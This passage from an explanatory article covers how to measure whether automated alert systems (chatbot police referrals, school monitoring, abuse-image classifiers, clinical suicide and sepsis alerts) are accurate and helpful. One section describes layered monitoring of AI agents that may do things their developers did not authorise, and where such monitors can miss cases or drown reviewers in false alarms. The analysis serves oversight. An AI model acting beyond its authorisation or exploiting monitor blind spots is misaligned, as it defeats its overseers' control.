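OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release on August 13. He must have been arrested around June 20, before the third quarter began, so this referral can't be one of that quarter's 200. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

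Meta made more than 19,000 emergency referrals across Facebook and Instagram last year. That figure can't show whether OpenAI refers too few people, because OpenAI's 200 referrals concern possible violence against others, and the companies' services and users also differ. Meta is now building a way to contact emergency services when someone talking to its chatbot appears to be at imminent risk of suicide.

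OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It says the reports will cover how well its safeguards work, but it has not committed to publishing error rates or the outcomes of referrals.

### Monitoring software in schools

Many American school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and notifies staff of possible self-harm, violence or bullying. Records that the Associated Press obtained from some of these districts in 2025 give a better idea of what happens after an alert.

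In Lawrence, Kansas, software from the company Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from students' homework. About one alert in three needed some attention, a much higher share than in most hospital studies. But some alerts were for common and fairly minor problems, so the share that involved a student in serious danger must have been lower.

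In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which a student was taken for a psychiatric examination without consent, or about one alert in seven. These figures don't show how many of the examinations were needed. Some of these students may have been in immediate danger, but a forced examination can be frightening, and a student who goes through one needlessly may be less willing to ask for help later.

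OpenAI says that its alerts to parents about violent activity are not meant to cover fiction, games, news, politics or general anger. These exclusions are sensible because such topics are likely to cause false alarms, but reviewers still have to judge whether a student is writing a story or planning violence. A teacher who receives an alert about a violent story can often recognise it as an assignment, and a parent may too. A reviewer at an AI company has never met the student and may not know what the class is reading.

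### Fewer flags for the same number of abusive images

Companies publish more about the accuracy of software that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI released a new classifier in November 2026 and offered it free to vetted organisations. In a test on images users uploaded, the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse.

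The two figures describe the same result. If the number of true flags stays the same while the total number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, the PPV rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. Neither figure gives the PPV itself, and how much the improvement matters depends on the starting PPV.

| PPV of the old tool | PPV of the new classifier | Reduction in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8% | 49% |
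| 20% | 38% | 60% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

In every row, reviewers have 48% fewer images to look at. That is valuable in itself, because the work is distressing and false alarms take time away from real cases. But only in the last row could reviewers start to trust a flag without checking it.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported figures of their own:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. This is a PPV, but only for the flags the classifier was surest about.
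- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This measures what the company did, and it may have had reasons not to ban a user whose image was correctly flagged.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a sensitivity, and says nothing about false alarms.

The figures aren't comparable, and may not apply to services where abusive images are rarer. The 72% figure means more than a quarter of even the high-confidence flags were not confirmed as new abuse material, so a person should look at the image before anyone accuses the user of a serious crime.

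OpenAI also introduced warnings for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. After a first attempt, ChatGPT explains the consequences, points the user towards help, removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. This escalation follows the decision rule for thresholds, since a mistaken 24-hour suspension does much less harm than a mistaken report, and repeated attempts are stronger evidence than one.

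### Alerts about AI agents

AI companies also monitor their own systems. An AI agent carries out tasks such as writing and running code, often for hours without supervision, and may do something its developers did not authorise. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring:

1. Probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity.
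2. Another AI model reviews what the agent did.
3. An investigative agent examines the case.
4. A further automated investigation follows.

People then respond to what the software has found. Each layer checks what the one before it passed on. As an invented example, suppose that agents complete ten million tasks a week and seriously misbehave in 100 of them, and that each layer passes on 95% of the real cases and 5% of the harmless ones. The table shows what would reach human staff.

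| Monitoring | Real cases | Harmless cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 95 | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| Four layers with independent errors | 81 | 62 | 57% |
| Four layers with shared errors | 81 | 62,500 | 0.13% |

If the layers' errors are independent, four layers cut an impossible workload to about 143 alerts a week but miss 14 more real cases. The last row assumes that each later layer has a 50% chance of flagging a harmless case that the first layer flagged. This could happen if the layers rely on similar AI models that flag the same innocent behaviour. Staff would then have more than 400 times as many alerts to read.

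False alarms about agents do less harm than false alarms about people. Pausing an agent wastes some time and computing power, while reporting a user can frighten a family or bring police to someone's door. Staff can also read a full record of what the agent did, so, unlike a bank investigator who reports a customer, they can often find out whether the alert was right. A company can therefore justify a much lower threshold for pausing an agent than for reporting a user, as long as it has enough people to review the alerts.

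Misses are harder to measure. OpenAI has said that an earlier monitor for its coding agents flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out anything that both the employees and the monitor missed. OpenAI now also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic. If the audits include a random sample of tasks that no monitor flagged, they could provide the first real estimate of how much the system misses.

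## How to measure whether an alert does any good

Checking a random sample of unflagged cases can show how much a system misses, but not whether its alerts help anyone. An alert helps only if it arrives and someone notices it, acts on it and chooses a response that improves the outcome for the person concerned. Each step needs its own measure, because a system can do well at one and fail at the next.

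### From alert to outcome

| Step | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Alerts delivered per 1,000 people monitored | One person may account for many alerts |
| Seen | Share opened, and time on screen | People can open an alert without reading it |
| Acted on | Share followed by the recommended action | Recipients may accept by reflex |
| Acted on appropriately | Share of responses that independent reviewers judge correct | Reviewers who know the outcome judge with hindsight |
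| Better outcome | Event rate with alerts compared with the rate without them | Rare events need very large groups |

A model can generate many more alerts than clinicians receive, because many hospitals mute an alert for a while after it first appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the revised Epic sepsis model. With muting included, the model's AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

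How long an alert stays on screen gives some idea of whether anyone read it. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a reminder at a Singapore hospital to check whether patients still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts, usually within three seconds. The average time they spent on each alert fell from 5.9 seconds at first to 2.4 by the sixtieth. But some quick dismissals were probably reasonable, because an alert that hadn't been dealt with returned whenever a doctor reopened the record.

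Opening an alert doesn't mean acting on it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* found that doctors went straight to the patient's record after only 34% of the 616 alerts they opened.

An alert can have a low override rate because doctors accept it by reflex. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (Hong, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes opioids to a patient at high risk of overdose. If the patient has no recent order for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, the alert preselects "order". Otherwise it preselects "do not order". A doctor who always clicked "accept" without reading would never override the alert, and would often make the right choice by luck.

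A high override rate can reflect careful work, as it often did with allergy warnings. Doctors in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure. Their most common reason, given 283 times, was that they would measure the pressure again. Sometimes the alert is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that went off because of old diagnoses, such as depression, instead of the reason for the patient's admission. Nurses also had no way to act on the alert.

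To judge whether clinicians respond to alerts appropriately, reviewers should examine a random sample that includes both accepted and dismissed alerts. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that close agreement between clinicians and a model may mean that clinicians rely on it too much.

### Cases nobody checks

Organisations investigate the cases their systems flag and rarely look at the rest, so they don't know the systems' sensitivity. Suppose software monitors a million users and flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 300 of these are real cases. The PPV is 30%. If 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged users is also a real case, the system has missed about 100 and its sensitivity is 75%. If the figure is 1 in 1,000, it has missed 999 and its sensitivity is 23%.

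Reviewers can estimate how many real cases an alert misses by reading a random sample of unflagged cases, but the sample has to be large. If they read 3,000 and find no real cases, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), so the alert's sensitivity could be as low as 23%. They would have to read 30,000 without finding a real case to be reasonably sure that the sensitivity was at least 75%.

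Sampling more heavily just below the threshold takes less work, because missed cases are more likely there. If reviewers check one in ten of the 10,000 users with the highest scores below the threshold and find 5 real cases, they can estimate that this group contains 50. They still need to sample some users with the lowest scores, since a system may give low scores to a kind of danger it doesn't recognise.

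Health systems can check death registers for missed suicide deaths. Attempts are harder to count because, as Stumbo and colleagues acknowledge, records may omit people who never sought care afterwards.

### When an alert prevents the event

Suppose that 64 of 1,000 flagged patients would attempt suicide without help, and that clinicians prevent a fifth of these attempts. The records then show about 51 attempts, so the PPV appears to fall from 6.4% to 5.1%. If clinicians prevented all 64 attempts, the measured PPV would be zero and every alert would look like a false alarm.

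Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction:

PPV without the effect of alerts = observed PPV + (events prevented / alerts sent)

In the example, adding back 13 prevented attempts per 1,000 alerts restores the original 6.4%. In one of their simulations, alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points. Without this correction, that made the sensitivity look about 40% lower than it was and the PPV about 65% lower. But the correction requires a good estimate of how many events the treatment prevents, which is one of the most uncertain figures in suicide prevention.

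A harmful response to an alert can make a model look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the dying cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. Patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy, lose the treatment and die sooner, so the model distinguishes the two groups even better than before. Similarly, if an unwanted police visit drove someone to attempt suicide, the records would show a correct alert.

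### Training on data that alerts have changed

Developers often retrain a model on recent data to keep it accurate, but once alerts have begun, those data include the effects of the alerts. Suppose an emergency visit for self-harm triggers an alert, and the follow-up call prevents many suicide attempts. A model retrained on these records will assign such visits a fairly low risk and stop flagging them, so patients who still need the calls will no longer get them.

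ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation of this problem using 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. If its specificity had started at 95%, even a 9% loss would have raised its false positive rate from 5% to about 14%. One model can also distort the data for another. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a model to predict kidney injury.

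Retraining can also reinforce a bad decision. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a group of transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital denies life support to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%, so these patients die, and the retrained model predicts a zero chance of survival for similar patients.

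The researchers who ran the simulation recommend that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction has influenced, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. Developers can then exclude those patients or adjust for the influence. But excluding them may leave too few high-risk cases to learn from. Withholding some alerts at random avoids this by leaving a group of high-risk patients whose records the alerts have not affected.

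### Records that follow the alert

Researchers often judge an alert using records created by the people who received it. A clinician who sees a suicide-risk alert is more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts, and so to record them. The alert then appears more accurate than the same score would if clinicians never saw it, even if unflagged patients have suicidal thoughts just as often and nobody asks about them.

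The choices on the screen can also affect what people record. In Hong and colleagues' system, selecting "patient has naloxone" or "alert not relevant" hides the alert for a year, while selecting "not the right time" hides it for only a week. A doctor who is tired of the alert therefore has a reason to choose one of the first two, even if it isn't true.

Ideally, the people who judge outcomes shouldn't know which cases triggered an alert. Cases where the AI and a human reviewer disagree also need a second look, because the human isn't always right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and hospital staff extracted the same information from records, and human error caused nearly half of their disagreements.

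### Silent running and random assignment

If a system first runs silently, as Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model did, its alerts can't prevent events or influence what people record. Silent running also shows how many alerts to expect. Walsh and colleagues used their silent test to estimate that their trial of suicide-risk alerts would include about 15 patients a week in each group.

Silent tests are often less thorough than they could be. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC or PPV, but far fewer described checking the system's output against the patients' actual condition. Even a thorough silent test, like a test on past records, can't show whether alerts help. Silent tests also need a rule for emergencies, because a researcher who reads an explicit suicide plan can't ignore it for the sake of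 the study.

Researchers can measure benefit by sending alerts about a random half of flagged patients and comparing the two groups. This solves the prevention problem, because the patients without alerts show what would have happened anyway. However, a clinician who treats patients from both groups may change how they care for all of them. Assigning whole clinics at random avoids this but requires more patients, since people at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

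Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to defend once clinicians depend on them. The best time for a randomised trial is therefore before the alert becomes routine. Researchers can also introduce the alert at different clinics in random order, as the trial in three US health systems does, but they then have to separate its effect from other changes over time.

If it would be unethical to withhold alerts from everyone in a control group, researchers can randomise only the borderline cases. For example, a clinic could always send an alert when the estimated risk is above 5%, never send one when it is below 2%, and decide at random in between. The value of an alert is most uncertain in these borderline cases, and the results show directly whether the threshold should move.

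### Comparing people just above and below the threshold

If randomisation isn't possible, researchers can use regression discontinuity, which compares people whose scores fall just above and just below the alert threshold. The two groups should be nearly identical except that one triggers alerts, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* uses this method to study the "abnormal" label on a blood test. Men just above and below the limit have practically the same risk of cancer, so any jump in follow-up tests at that point comes from the label.

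Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used this method at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's risk score reached 65 out of 100, an alert told the nurse and doctor to meet and discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients just above and just below the threshold, using about 950 whose scores were within seven points of it. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1) in the share of patients who had an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. There was no such fall at the threshold when the hospital calculated scores without sending alerts, which makes the result more convincing.

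The benefit to patients is less certain. Calling the emergency team and moving a patient are staff decisions, and a team that has just discussed a patient may feel less need to do either. Deaths did not clearly change, and the main result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold. The method also provides little evidence about patients with much higher scores.

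Results can depend heavily on the curve that researchers fit to the data. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* examined the effect of contacting a family doctor when someone's depression score crossed a threshold. The estimated effect was a significant fall of 1.08 points with a straight line, but a non-significant rise of 1.08 points with one of the more flexible curves.

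### Planted test cases

Researchers can measure sensitivity directly by planting cases with known answers, as Common Sense Media did with its fictional teenagers on ChatGPT. Planted cases test the software and the human reviewers together. If 45 of 50 lead to an alert, the sensitivity for cases of that kind is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%.

The result applies only to cases like the planted ones, and real people in danger may be less explicit. Testers also have to intercept the alerts before they reach the police or another emergency service. An operator can run such tests regularly and trace each miss to the software or a reviewer.

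### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on how common the event is. If p₁ is the event rate without alerts and p₂ is the rate with them, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of the stated size, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. The table shows the numbers needed to detect a 20% reduction.

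| Event and group | Rate without alerts | Rate with alerts | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt within 90 days, all patients | 0.6% | 0.48% | 58,500 |
| Suicide attempt within 90 days, flagged patients | 6.4% | 5.12% | 5,200 |
| Suicide death within a year, general population | 15.34 per 100,000 | 12.27 per 100,000 | 2.3 million |

Limiting the trial to flagged patients cuts the number of people needed by more than 90%. The real advantage is larger, because the first row assumes that alerts reduce attempts by 20% among all patients, including those who never trigger one. If only 41% of attempts occur among flagged patients, as Kline-Simon and colleagues found, a 20% reduction in that group is an 8% reduction overall, and a trial of all patients would need about 365,000 people per group.

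The estimate of 5,200 people per group is optimistic because it is based on a 20% reduction in attempts across all flagged patients, including those whose clinicians don't act on the alert. If clinicians act on 42% of alerts and prevent a fifth of attempts among those patients, the overall reduction is 8.4% and each group needs about 31,000 people. Randomising whole clinics instead of individual patients also increases the number needed. If each clinic contributes 100 flagged patients whose outcomes are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.01), the original 5,200 becomes about 10,300.

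By contrast, Walsh and colleagues needed only 75 patients per group for a 90% chance of showing that pop-ups made clinicians choose to assess patients more often, because they expected the pop-ups to raise the rate from 5% to 20%. This is why most trials measure what clinicians do instead of what happens to patients.

### Intermediate outcomes

Researchers can rule out an alert by measuring whether it leads clinicians to do more assessments, write more safety plans or respond faster. A small trial can establish that clinicians behave the same with and without the alert, in which case it can't improve patients' health. Improvement on these measures is good evidence of benefit only if other research has shown that such changes lead to better health. Alerts for kidney injury, for example, increased diagnosis and testing without reducing deaths.

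*AI as an intervention* recommends that trials measure the main health outcome and safety, and justify any other measure by its connection to the main outcome. Combining several measures can hide a lack of benefit. The overdose trial's main measure counts a patient as a success if any one of six favourable signs is present, including the absence of an overdose. Only about 1 in 333 flagged patients is likely to overdose within three months, so if the researchers apply the definition literally, nearly every patient will count as a success even if the alert does nothing.

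### Harm to people wrongly flagged

At a PPV of 6.4%, about 94 of every 100 flagged patients will not attempt suicide in the period covered. Some of them may still welcome a call, but others may find being asked about suicide insulting, face an unwanted police visit or lose trust in their clinician. A warning that stays in someone's medical record can also influence how later doctors treat them.

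Trials can miss these harms by relying on the wrong sources. Walsh and colleagues reported no adverse events, but their data came from clicks, medical records and clinicians' comments, which would not include a patient who felt humiliated and said nothing.

If someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and the police arrive, they may never mention such thoughts to it again. The company then sees fewer alerts, which looks like an improvement. An anonymous survey can help to show whether fewer people are having suicidal thoughts or fewer are disclosing them. If as many people as before report suicidal thoughts in the survey but fewer mention them to the chatbot, the alerts may be discouraging people from talking.

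Common harms are easier to detect than a fall in suicide attempts. Suppose that 20% of patients normally miss their next appointment, and that being flagged raises this to 25%. A trial with about 1,100 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could therefore find out whether an alert causes missed appointments, long before they knew whether it prevented suicide attempts.

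Researchers should also ask patients what they think of being flagged. Stumbo and colleagues report that both patients and clinicians worry about coercive or inappropriate treatment. Their protocol describes surveys of clinicians before and after the alert is introduced, but no equivalent survey of patients.

Such a survey could ask whether people knew that software had assessed them, whether the response helped, and whether they would answer honestly next time. It should include both people who were in danger and people who were not. If the alert went to a parent, researchers should question the teenager separately. The people who were most upset may not reply, so the response rate matters too.

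### Figures an operator should publish

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in routine use. A total on its own, such as OpenAI's count of police referrals, adds little to that evidence. Outsiders could judge an alert system from the figures below if the operator defined the event and the period covered.

| Figure | Denominator |
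|---|---|
| People flagged, and alerts sent | All people monitored |
| Alerts that proved true, proved false or remain unresolved | All alerts sent |
| Real cases found below the threshold | Unflagged cases in a random sample |
| Planted cases that led to an alert | All planted cases |
| Alerts acted on, with the median time taken | All alerts sent |
| Responses that independent reviewers judged appropriate | Accepted and dismissed alerts in a random sample |
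| Events with alerts and events without them | People in each group of a controlled comparison |
| Police visits, forced examinations and account bans | False alerts |
| Flagged people who say the response helped or harmed them | Flagged people who replied, with the number asked |
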